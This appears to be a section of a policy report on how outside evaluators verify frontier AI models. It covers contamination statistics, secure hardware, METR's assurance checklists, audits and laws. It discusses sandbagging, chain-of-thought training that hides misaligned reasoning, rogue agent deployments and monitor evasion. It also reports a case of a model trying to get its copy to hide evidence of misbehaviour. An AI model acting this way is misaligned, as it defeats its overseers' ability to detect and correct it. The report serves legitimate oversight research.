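### How large a gap a holdout set can reveal

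Suppose that an evaluator has 100 shared questions and 100 holdout questions of equal difficulty, and a model solves about 80% of them. If p is the model's accuracy and n is the number of questions in each set, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is

√(p(1 − p)/n + p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.16/100 + 0.16/100) = 0.057,

or 5.7 percentage points. To limit false alarms to 5%, the evaluator can report contamination only if the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The total is 2.8 × 5.7, or about 16 points.

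Turning the formula round gives the number of questions needed to detect a gap of d:

n = 2p(1 − p) × (2.8/d)².

For a five-point gap, n = 0.32 × (2.8/0.05)², or about 1,000 questions in each set.

| Questions in each set | Standard error of the gap | Gap caught with 80% power | Chance of catching a five-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.7 points | 16 points | 14% |
| 250 | 3.6 points | 10 points | 29% |
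| 500 | 2.5 points | 7 points | 51% |
| 1,000 | 1.8 points | 5 points | 80% |

Five points can easily change a ranking, but few evaluators have the resources to write 2,000 expert-level biology questions. With fewer questions, they will usually miss contamination of this size.

Memorisation is harder to detect in a model that already scores well. A model that can solve 80% of the questions without memorised answers can gain at most 20 points by memorising the rest. Scores vary less as they approach 100%, so a gap of only about 13 points gives the evaluator an 80% chance of noticing. To produce that gap, the model would still have to memorise about two thirds of the answers it would otherwise get wrong.

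The evaluator can make the comparison more precise by using other models' results to estimate how hard each question is, then correcting for one set being harder than the other. If difficulty explained half of the variation in scores, the smallest detectable gap with 100 questions in each set would fall from 16 points to about 11. Running each question several times also helps, but less than adding questions, because chance still affects which questions are in each set.

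If a model scores clearly higher on the shared questions than on the holdout questions, that is good evidence that it has seen the shared ones, provided that the evaluator assigned questions to the two sets at random. It doesn't show whether the developer used them deliberately or picked them up from a leaked copy online. Similar scores are weaker evidence that the model hasn't seen the shared questions. The holdout questions could have leaked as well, or the developer could have trained the model on thousands of similar questions, which would raise both scores equally.

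### The mutual privacy problem

The two promises are hard to verify together because each side wants to see what the other wants to hide. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* calls this the mutual privacy problem and defines it with sets. Let P be the information that one side wants to keep private and R the information that it requires from the other. With D for the developer and E for the evaluator, the problem arises when

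P_D ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_D ≠ ∅.

The developer and the evaluator each keep secrets that the other needs. The evaluator needs to know, for example, the exact version of the model. The developer has no legitimate need for the test questions, but it does want to know that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits and protecting the model, and monitoring this can expose the questions.

Evaluators who keep their methods secret may lose useful help from the developer, which is one argument for keeping less secret. After an early audit by the group that became METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. A developer can often provide that help without seeing the questions, by giving the evaluator more information about the model. The evaluator may waste some time rediscovering what the developer already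 knew, but it keeps its independence.

A trusted third party could hold both the model and the test, run the evaluation and pass on only the results. This requires no new technology, but developers would have to hand over some control, and both sides would have to agree on a third party they trust.

### Secure hardware

Some recent chips can take over part of the intermediary's role. They contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents even the computer's owner can't read or alter. An evaluation that used one could work as follows:

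1. The developer calculates a hash of the model's weights and gives it to the evaluator. A hash is a short code that, in practice, changes if any part of a file changes, but does not reveal the file's contents.
2. The developer sends the encrypted weights into the protected area, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions.
3. The chip calculates its own hash of the weights and software it has loaded, and signs the result with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer.
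4. The evaluator checks the signature and compares the hashes. The test then runs, and only the agreed results leave the protected area.
5. After the release, the chips that serve the public produce signed hashes too, and anyone can compare them with the hash from the test.

The last step would replace the developer's written confirmation with evidence that outsiders could check. It could also help with contamination, because if the developer commits to a model's hash before the evaluator writes the questions, that model cannot have trained on them.

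Cai and colleagues measured what this protection costs by running Llama 3 8B on a single Nvidia H100 chip, with and without it.

| Measure | Requests at once | Without protection | With protection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% longer |
| Wait for the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% longer |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15% fewer |
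| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 3% fewer |

The last row matters most to a company that serves many customers at once. At the rate in that row, protection would add about $300 to a test that costs $10,000 to run. These figures come from a small model on one chip. The largest models run on many chips that exchange data, so the cost of protecting them could be different.

The practical obstacles are larger than the loss of speed. The developer needs suitable chips and must be willing to provide signed hashes for both its public service and the test. Both sides also need to inspect the software inside the protected area, since a flawed program could leak the questions or the weights. An early demonstration of a private evaluation in secure hardware could run only benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. At least one leading developer has since been willing to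 try a private evaluation, in AVERI's encrypted test of Gemini.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could provide similar evidence without relying on a special chip. The developer would publish a cryptographic commitment to the weights, which works much like the hash, and would supply with each answer a proof that the committed model produced that answer to that question. The evaluator could check the proof without learning anything about the weights.

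Producing these proofs takes far more computation than running the model. Cai and colleagues describe the overhead for large models as "substantial" and consider secure hardware more practical. The proofs also do not automatically protect the evaluator's privacy. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* examined two proposals for audits with zero-knowledge proofs and found that both assumed the developer could see the whole audit.

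### What a proof leaves open

With secure hardware, the evaluator has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the developer. If someone finds a flaw in the chip or steals a signing key, the evaluator can no longer rely on the signed hashes. A zero-knowledge proof does not require trust in the manufacturer, but it covers only the calculations its designers included.

Evaluators could compare hashes to confirm that two model files are identical, but a mismatch would show only that something had changed. Compressing a model or fixing a minor fault changes the hash as completely as replacing the model would. Developers update their products often, so evaluators would regularly find mismatches and would have to retest to find out which ones mattered.

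The proof also has to cover everything that affects the answers. If the developer runs a filter or adds a system prompt outside the protected area, the model may behave differently for customers even though its hash matches. The developer could also send some customers' requests to another machine, so someone would have to check signatures at launch and then continue checking them on ordinary traffic.

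Even with complete proof of which weights answered every question, an evaluator would not know whether the model had sandbagged, whether the harness had lowered its score, or what the developer had used to train it.

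## Facts that only the developer can confirm

An evaluator's conclusion also depends on facts about the developer's conduct that never appear in the model's answers. The evaluator usually has to ask the developer for these facts.

Only the developer can confirm how it trained the model's chain of thought. If it penalised the model for writing about sandbagging or deception in its reasoning, the model may have stopped writing about them without changing its behaviour, and the reasoning would look much like that of a harmless model.

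Evaluators also need to know whether the company has a stronger model that it hasn't shared. Testing one model reveals little about another, and METR studies some dangers that could arise inside a company before any release.

The developer's staff may have used the model for months and seen rare failures that an evaluator with ten working days would miss. They may also know of a tool format or a setting that greatly improves the model's performance. An evaluator who doesn't know about it will score the model too low and may never notice.

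### The assurance checklist

METR lists the assumptions behind its conclusion and asks the developer to confirm each one. It first did so in 2025, for its evaluation of GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading.

METR used the checklist again for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and this time it published a table summarising OpenAI's answers. It wanted to know whether that model, or others OpenAI might build in the next six months, could make AI researchers more than ten times faster or keep themselves running independently of humans. METR sent the checklist on 5 November and received answers to the most critical parts on 10 November, which left four days for follow-up questions before it gave OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. METR assumed the answers were true and did not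 verify them.

| OpenAI's statement | Conclusion it supports | If the statement were false |
|---|---|---|
| No direct training pressure led the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Finding no sandbagging in the chain of thought is evidence that the model did its best | Clean reasoning could be a product of training, and the score could be too low |
| OpenAI did not artificially suppress relevant abilities | A failed task shows a lack of ability | Someone could restore the ability with further training |
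| OpenAI shared every method it knew to improve performance drastically | METR's setup came close to the model's best | OpenAI's own staff could get much more from the model than METR measured |
| OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results | The outside and internal tests agree | METR would have published a conclusion that OpenAI had reason to doubt |
| OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work | The model had no easy opportunity to tamper with the evidence | The model could have influenced the information that METR received |

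How much METR could learn from reading the chain of thought depends on the developer's statement about it. METR examined 81 transcripts and found no sign of sandbagging. It searched most of them with an AI monitor that had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier trial.

Suppose METR had started out with a 10% suspicion that the model was sandbagging, and treat the whole search as a single test. If the model writes down what it is thinking, finding nothing reduces the suspicion to

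0.1 × 0.21 / (0.1 × 0.21 + 0.9) = 0.023,

or about 2%. If the model has learned to keep such thoughts out of its reasoning, the monitor would find nothing whether or not it was sandbagging, and the suspicion would stay at 10%. The search is therefore worth much less if OpenAI's statement is wrong.

METR also had to allow for the possibility that OpenAI had stronger models internally. It measured a time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes and projected it forward, assuming that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days earlier. This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR considered a time horizon below 20 hours too short to pose the dangers it was studying.

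The result depends heavily on the assumption that OpenAI was 60 days ahead. If it had been 180 days ahead, the extra 120 days would have added about one doubling at the faster of the two growth rates METR considered, raising the worst case to almost 27 hours. METR later received confidential information that made it more confident in the 20-hour limit. The published table says only that OpenAI "shared confidential information related to our assumptions", so readers can't tell what OpenAI confirmed.

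METR could partly check one of the answers. It tried the model in Codex and in a simple harness with compaction, and the model seemed to do worse in both than in METR's own harness. But this check covers only methods METR already knew about.

A developer's statement can also be worded so that it is true without ruling out the problem it addresses. OpenAI ruled out "direct" training pressure on the chain of thought, but training a model's final answers to look harmless may indirectly change the model's reasoning. Similarly, a statement that no evidence is "known" covers only what the company has looked for and what the person answering has heard about.

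### A wrong answer from a cooperative developer

In August 2025, METR asked Anthropic about a longer checklist of ten assumptions while reviewing the company's argument that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) includes the assumptions but not Anthropic's answers, which METR could not publish.

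Several of the assumptions are about whether the visible reasoning is complete. Anthropic had to say whether the model did unusually large amounts of computation between pieces of text, since a model that can think without writing could plan something that no monitor would see. METR also asked whether any earlier checkpoint had deliberately underperformed. It asked whether Anthropic had run monitoring that should have caught this, because a company that didn't look could truthfully report that it had seen nothing.

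Anthropic first answered that it had put only negligible training pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of its risk report and later published information about the issue in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

The correction slightly reduced METR's confidence in Anthropic's conclusion, because METR thought that Opus 4 might pursue misaligned goals without writing about them, especially if training had discouraged such writing. METR still agreed that the risk was low, largely because Opus 4 was not capable enough to do serious damage. That reason will not apply to much more capable models, so the same wrong answer would do more harm to a future review.

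The episode is evidence of Anthropic's good faith, since the company searched its own records and reported something that weakened its case. It also shows how much METR depended on that good faith. A company trying to game the review could have repeated its first answer, and METR had no access to the training records that might have contradicted it. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method, though it had relied on them in judging that Opus 4 was not a dramatic leap over earlier models. This kind of review can find gaps in an honest company's argument, but it would not protect against deliberate deception.

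### The Frontier Risk Report

In 2026 METR extended its questions from single models to whole companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. METR intends to repeat the assessment periodically instead of waiting for a release, because a company can use a powerful model internally for months before the public sees it.

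The pilot had four stages:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.
2. METR tested the models and wrote a private report for each company.
3. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose.
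4. METR wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve.

METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence by means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make it robust against efforts to shut it down.

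The conclusion depends on the companies having shared their most capable models. A model well below the public state of the art would have looked suspicious, but if a company had withheld a model slightly better than the one it shared, METR's tests of the shared model would not have revealed this. Companies also develop models continuously, so "most capable" needs a date and a rule about whether unfinished checkpoints count.

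Readers learned less than METR did. The companies removed some interesting supporting details, and METR did not flag the removals. A company could also withdraw unannounced at any point until it approved the use of its information. METR wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

METR reused the pilot's questionnaire a month later, when OpenAI updated its answers to the key claims for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also told METR about incidents from internal use, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found this reassuring because monitoring that caught these incidents would probably also catch worse behaviour. It gave similar weight to OpenAI's practice of not training against the chain of thought.

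On this reasoning, a future model with far fewer reported incidents could be more worrying. The model might be better behaved, or it might have learned to evade the monitors, and METR considers it impossible to tell which in an ordinary pre-deployment evaluation.

### More reliance on the developer's evidence

METR's 2026 evaluations of Anthropic's models show why the developer's answers have become more important. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged the model to be roughly in line with the existing trend, and a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic supported that view. The September list of METR's evaluation reports omits this evaluation, so it is incomplete even for published evaluations.

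By September, the developer's information had become a main source. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied primarily on scores from 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one Anthropic employee, along with background trends. It also ran a few tests of its own. METR (2026) concluded that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1. It based this mainly on one test in which models compete to train a small language model efficiently, and on what Anthropic said in a questionnaire and an interview.

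In a narrow evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, METR (2026) asked whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had API access for ten business days and used five tasks. It did not try to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or assess the model's alignment (whether its goals match what its developer intends).

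Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 nevertheless cited external testing to support its statement that internal measures did not show that AI had doubled the pace of the company's development for a sustained period. It called the testing "consistent with this determination". If this refers to METR's evaluation, the support is weak, because five tasks can show that a model still fails at parts of a researcher's job but can't measure how fast a company is progressing.

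#### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR was collecting better evidence by then. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held around 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

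METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On that assumption, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), with a range of 1.4 to 2.4. Anthropic's statement in the system card could therefore have been right, but the evidence was much less clear than the words "consistent with" suggested.

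METR read the private version of Anthropic's risk report and a large amount of other internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out of the same exercise. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

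A second review of the same risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), drew on much less evidence, relying solely on the company's own internal report. Reviewers with only that report can point out a weak argument or a contradiction, but they are unlikely to discover an incident that the company left out.

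Anthropic gives evaluators deeper access to narrow the gap between what they understand and what the company understands, but the gap remains for everyone else. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about METR's report. Anthropic replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), refusing to provide the unredacted report or the omitted information. It accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called the decision a trade-off that it continues to assess.

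Byrne (2026) answered the same day and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December. The risk of helping other AI developers is a strong reason not to publish the report but a weaker reason not to let a committee read it in private, although every additional reader increases the risk of a leak.

#### Disclosure on a schedule

METR has proposed that developers work with it to produce and share evidence about loss of control. To assess alignment, it would analyse a developer's internal incidents and whether training might be suppressing signs of something worse. To assess control, it would examine whether the developer's agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them. It would also examine how much AI is speeding up the developer's own progress.

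Regular assessments would make some evasions harder. A company that omitted a serious incident in spring would have to keep its autumn account consistent with that omission. An assessor could also ask why a measure had disappeared from one assessment to the next. Because the assessments wouldn't depend on a launch date, they would also cover models the company uses internally but never releases. But METR's proposal is voluntary, and a company could still decide what to record.

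Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that private verification cannot yet do what people expect of it, because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly confirm or refute, and the science has no settled methods. She concludes that the evidence itself should be public, so that other researchers can dispute how to interpret it. Her argument fits METR's work at Anthropic well, where much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings. However, some of that evidence would be valuable to competitors, so Anthropic is unlikely to publish all of it voluntarily.

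### How much weight an unverified answer deserves

An unverified answer is still better than no answer, because the developer can face consequences if the answer is false. How serious they are depends on who can see the answer, who could contradict it and what other evidence exists.

A company risks its reputation when it gives an answer under its own name. If OpenAI's claim about the chain of thought turned out to be false, anyone could quote it from METR's published table. The risk is smaller when the answers stay private, as Anthropic's did in 2025, because a former employee or rival researcher who could recognize a false answer won't see it. METR's table also summarizes OpenAI's answers and doesn't name an employee responsible for each one. Publishing the exact answers with the role of the person responsible would give a company more reason to check them.

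A developer that knowingly gives a false answer could also face a legal claim, for example if it had promised in a contract to answer accurately or had given investors the same false answer. But the claimant would have to discover the falsehood and prove that the developer knew about it. Qualified wording makes this harder, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back may not want to sue.

#### Staff who could contradict the company

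METR asked Anthropic to let its own employees see the checklist answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other employees privately.

METR had interviewed only one person when it published the review, and that person reported nothing substantially inconsistent with the company's answers. If one in ten of the relevant staff knew a fact that contradicted an answer and would mention it if asked, a single interview would have a 10% chance of uncovering it, and 15 interviews would have a 79% chance (1 − 0.9^15).

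That calculation assumes that METR picks people at random and that they speak freely. Volunteers may be unusually loyal or critical, and an employee who fears losing their job may say nothing, which is why legal protection for whistleblowers matters. Companies also restrict their most sensitive projects to small teams. If only three people know about a stronger internal model, 15 interviews with other staff will not reveal it.

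METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the sabotage report or the evidence behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of relevant breaches of its safety policy. This reply is mildly reassuring, but METR could not check it either.

#### Agreement with other evidence

A developer's answer deserves more weight if independent evidence supports it. OpenAI told METR that the abilities of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were in line with the growth in effective training compute, and METR's own measurement was on trend. A false answer would have had to match a result that OpenAI did not control.

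However, the two pieces of evidence are less independent than they look. METR trusted its measurement partly because the chain of thought showed no sandbagging, and trusted the chain of thought partly because of OpenAI's statements about training. A model that sandbagged to get an unremarkable score would have produced the same agreement.

Evidence from other developers can reveal uncertainty that is not visible in one developer's data. When METR included models from all developers in its analysis of Anthropic's progress, the acceleration fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The comparison couldn't show which explanation was right.

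Some of the best outside evidence becomes available only after deployment. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

METR's later review of the argument about automated research relied even more on events after release. Anthropic had answered more than two dozen questions, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the company's report drew substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal tests. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It changed its mind partly because of its own later tests of the model. An evaluator who must reach a conclusion before launch does not have this later evidence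 and has to rely more on the developer's answers.

### Equal questions and unequal candour

Sending every developer the same questionnaire looks fair, but the answers can differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the models. Suppose an evaluator asks two companies how many times their agents have tried to get around a restriction. The number each company reports is

reported incidents = N × d × s,

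where N is the number that occurred, d is the share that the company detected and s is the share of those that it disclosed.

| | Incidents that occurred | Share detected | Share disclosed | Incidents reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 50 | 80% | 100% | 40 |
| Company B | 100 | 40% | 50% | 20 |

Company B had twice as many incidents as Company A but reports half as many. If it disclosed every incident it knew about, it would report 40, the same number as Company A. Even then, the two answers would not be comparable, because Company B monitors its agents less thoroughly, and a company that detects fewer of its incidents looks better on the questionnaire.

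Companies can also interpret the same question differently. One might consider a ten-percentage-point increase in scores "drastic" and share the method that produced it, while another might not mention it. A researcher who answers informally may volunteer a doubt that a lawyer at another company would remove. Neither company has lied, but the one that discloses more gives the evaluator more to criticise.

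Candour can expose a developer to criticism. In 2025, Anthropic corrected its answer about training pressure, and the corrected answer gave METR grounds for a significant criticism in a public review. If another company had made the same mistake and never checked, METR would have had less to criticise, and readers who compared the two reviews might have preferred the less careful company.

A developer can also be more or less open with an evaluator than with the public. In 2025, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted internal review and access to employees, but METR could not publish its checklist answers. OpenAI allowed METR to publish a summary of its answers for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Each company was more open in one respect, so a reader can't rank their openness from these documents. METR tried to avoid comparing companies in the *Frontier Risk Report*, which makes ranking them harder but gives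 companies one less reason to withhold information.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by asking how the company arrived at each answer. For incidents, they can ask what share of the agents' activity the company monitors, what it counts as an incident, and who searched the records. They can also estimate the detection rate, d, by staging harmless incidents and counting how many the company's monitors catch. If the monitors catch 12 out of 30, d is about 40%, and 40 detected incidents suggest that about 100 occurred. This assumes that real incidents are as easy to spot as staged ones.

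METR has already run a broadly similar test of Anthropic's monitoring from the inside, in an exercise that an Anthropic employee initiated, and it hopes to do the same at other companies. Until then, it will have better evidence about detection at Anthropic than at the others. Estimating s, the share of known incidents that a company discloses, is even harder, because the evaluator would need to compare the company's answers with its internal records.

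## Audits and laws that could compel compliance

An audit is an examination in which the evaluator has a right to see a company's records. The auditor can compare the company's claims with records it made before anyone asked, and the company may face a penalty if the two don't match. For example, an auditor with a right to see the company's incident log could work out what share of its known incidents the company had disclosed.

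### What a right to evidence changes

METR had to take on trust developers' statements that they had put no training pressure on the chain of thought, and Anthropic later corrected its statement. An auditor could check such a statement by asking for a list of training runs, choosing some at random and reading the settings that determined what the developer rewarded. If the developer had penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning in ten of 200 runs, an auditor who checked 30 runs would have an 81% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If there were only one such run, the chance would be 15%.

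This works only if the list is complete. A dishonest developer could leave runs off it, so the auditor also needs a separate record, such as a log of how the company used its computers. The auditor can also use company records to find out who ran a particular job and interview that person, instead of relying on volunteers.

A penalty deters a false answer only if it is large enough. If a company gains G from the answer, the chance of discovery is d, and the fine is F, the company expects to profit whenever G > d × F. With a fine of $1 million and a 50% chance of discovery, the expected cost is $500,000, which a company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about every nine hours. Lawsuits and lost customers would add to the cost, but a fine of this size does little by itself.

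### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by AVERI, gives the most detailed plan for such audits. It defines a frontier AI audit as one in which a third party rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both parts must be based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". The contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, organisations that could gain work from such a system.

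Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, as well as its models. An accurate evaluation of one model can still give a misleading picture of the developer, which may be running a riskier model internally. A company may also protect its public API well but store its model weights carelessly, so that a thief could take them and use the model without any of its filters.

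The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. They are different from the access levels AL1 to AL3.

| Level | Length | Main evidence | What the auditor could still miss | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, chain of thought, written statements about training | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed models, deliberate concealment | Already possible |
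| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Partial access to model internals, samples of training and test logs, records of computing use, interviews across several teams | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, detailed logs, authority to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
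| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent audit teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them, so an assurance checklist would be no more reliable than it is now. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's internal tests and uses statistical signatures to check that the audited model is the one the public gets. At AAL-3, the auditor verifies every important claim directly. Only AAL-4 is meant to work even when a well-resourced company is determined to cheat.

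Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They call AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible. The levels they recommend for now would therefore catch mistakes and negligence, but probably not careful fraud. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits, but concede that some other industries would not call work at this level an audit. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026. That work resembled an AAL-2 audit in its length and use of interviews, but it focused on how fast AI research was speeding up.

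Brundage and colleagues also borrow a rule from financial auditing. A financial auditor who cannot get enough evidence has to qualify the opinion or decline to give one. Similarly, they want AI auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without good reason, with a fair process for settling disputes. Under AEF-1, an evaluator discloses the gap and readers decide how to interpret it. An adverse inference would penalize the developer for withholding evidence. Without that penalty, a developer might prefer a report with gaps to one with bad news.

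### The European rules

The EU's code of practice comes closest to regulating the test itself. A developer that signs it agrees to have independent outsiders evaluate its most advanced models, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or an early search finds nobody qualified. To qualify, evaluators must have expertise in the risk concerned, experience testing models and suitable security, and must agree to protect confidential information.

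Besides its terms on time and resources, the code bars developers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of an outside test without the evaluator's permission, which addresses one route to contamination. Its main weakness is vagueness. Charnock and colleagues point out that it calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

The code also gives little detail on what makes an evaluator independent. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop, planned for July, on the independence and qualifications of evaluators whom developers engage. The selection criteria were experience in evaluating models or a record of work on AI governance. Some participants may therefore have helped to shape rules that determine whether their own organisations qualify, although writing good rules without them would be hard.

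Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents from a developer, require access to its model, and evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that refuse, or that supply incorrect or misleading information, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, which is large enough to discourage false answers.

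These powers belong to the Commission, so METR or SecureBio could not use them to demand a training log. The Commission doesn't have to examine each model before release. It can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or when the documents it has received are insufficient.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves more to the developer. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026) describes its approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and the report published with each new model must state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law sets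 no minimum evaluation time, so a developer can comply by reporting that it gave an evaluator three days.

SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The prohibition is not limited to public statements, so it could cover a developer's answers to an evaluator. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, an exemption that would probably have protected Anthropic's mistaken answer about training pressure.

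New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers above the same revenue threshold will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. These duties leave the terms of outside tests to the developer and the evaluator.

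According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

| Rule | Status | Main duty | Does it reach the conditions of testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, with the binding AI Act behind it | Outside evaluation of the most advanced models, with exceptions | Yes: access, time, staff and computing power |
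| California SB 53 | In force | Publish a framework, follow it and report incidents | No, but the developer must describe its use of outside assessors |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish a framework and report incidents | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Annual independent audit | Only as far as the audit covers the developer's commitments on testing |

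An audit against a developer's own framework can check only the commitments the developer made in it. If a company promised evaluators 20 business days of access, an auditor can check when their accounts opened and closed, but a promise of "appropriate" access leaves little to check. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, and a legal minimum for access would remove that reason.

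A company could also release several models between annual audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking each part of a company as often as it changes: management and security once or twice a year, training runs and releases as they happen, and the behaviour of the public product continuously. The Illinois audit best suits the parts that change slowly. It could establish whether a company routinely gives evaluators the access it promises, but would usually come too late to correct a particular test.

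#### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees can reveal things that no auditor thought to ask about, if they can speak without losing their jobs. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the law, if those staff are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give these staff a way to report anonymously within the company. The EU's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act.

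California's whistleblower protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to an outside evaluator such as METR. An engineer who adjusted the rewards in a training run may also not be protected, because that job is not mainly about managing risk. Extending the protection to anyone who answers an auditor's questions would make interviews more informative. For the highest assurance level, Brundage and colleagues propose rewards for employees who disclose unreported computing power.

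### Government testing by agreement

American and British institutes have tested unreleased models without a law that compels developers to take part. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024, which let that institute test major models before and after release. According to Brundage and colleagues, the American and British institutes have found safety problems that developers fixed before release. But a developer can stop offering its models or offer them late, as when UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6.

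The American government expanded its role in 2026 without making the tests compulsory. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had welcomed an executive order by President Trump on the review of frontier models. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for mandatory testing for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

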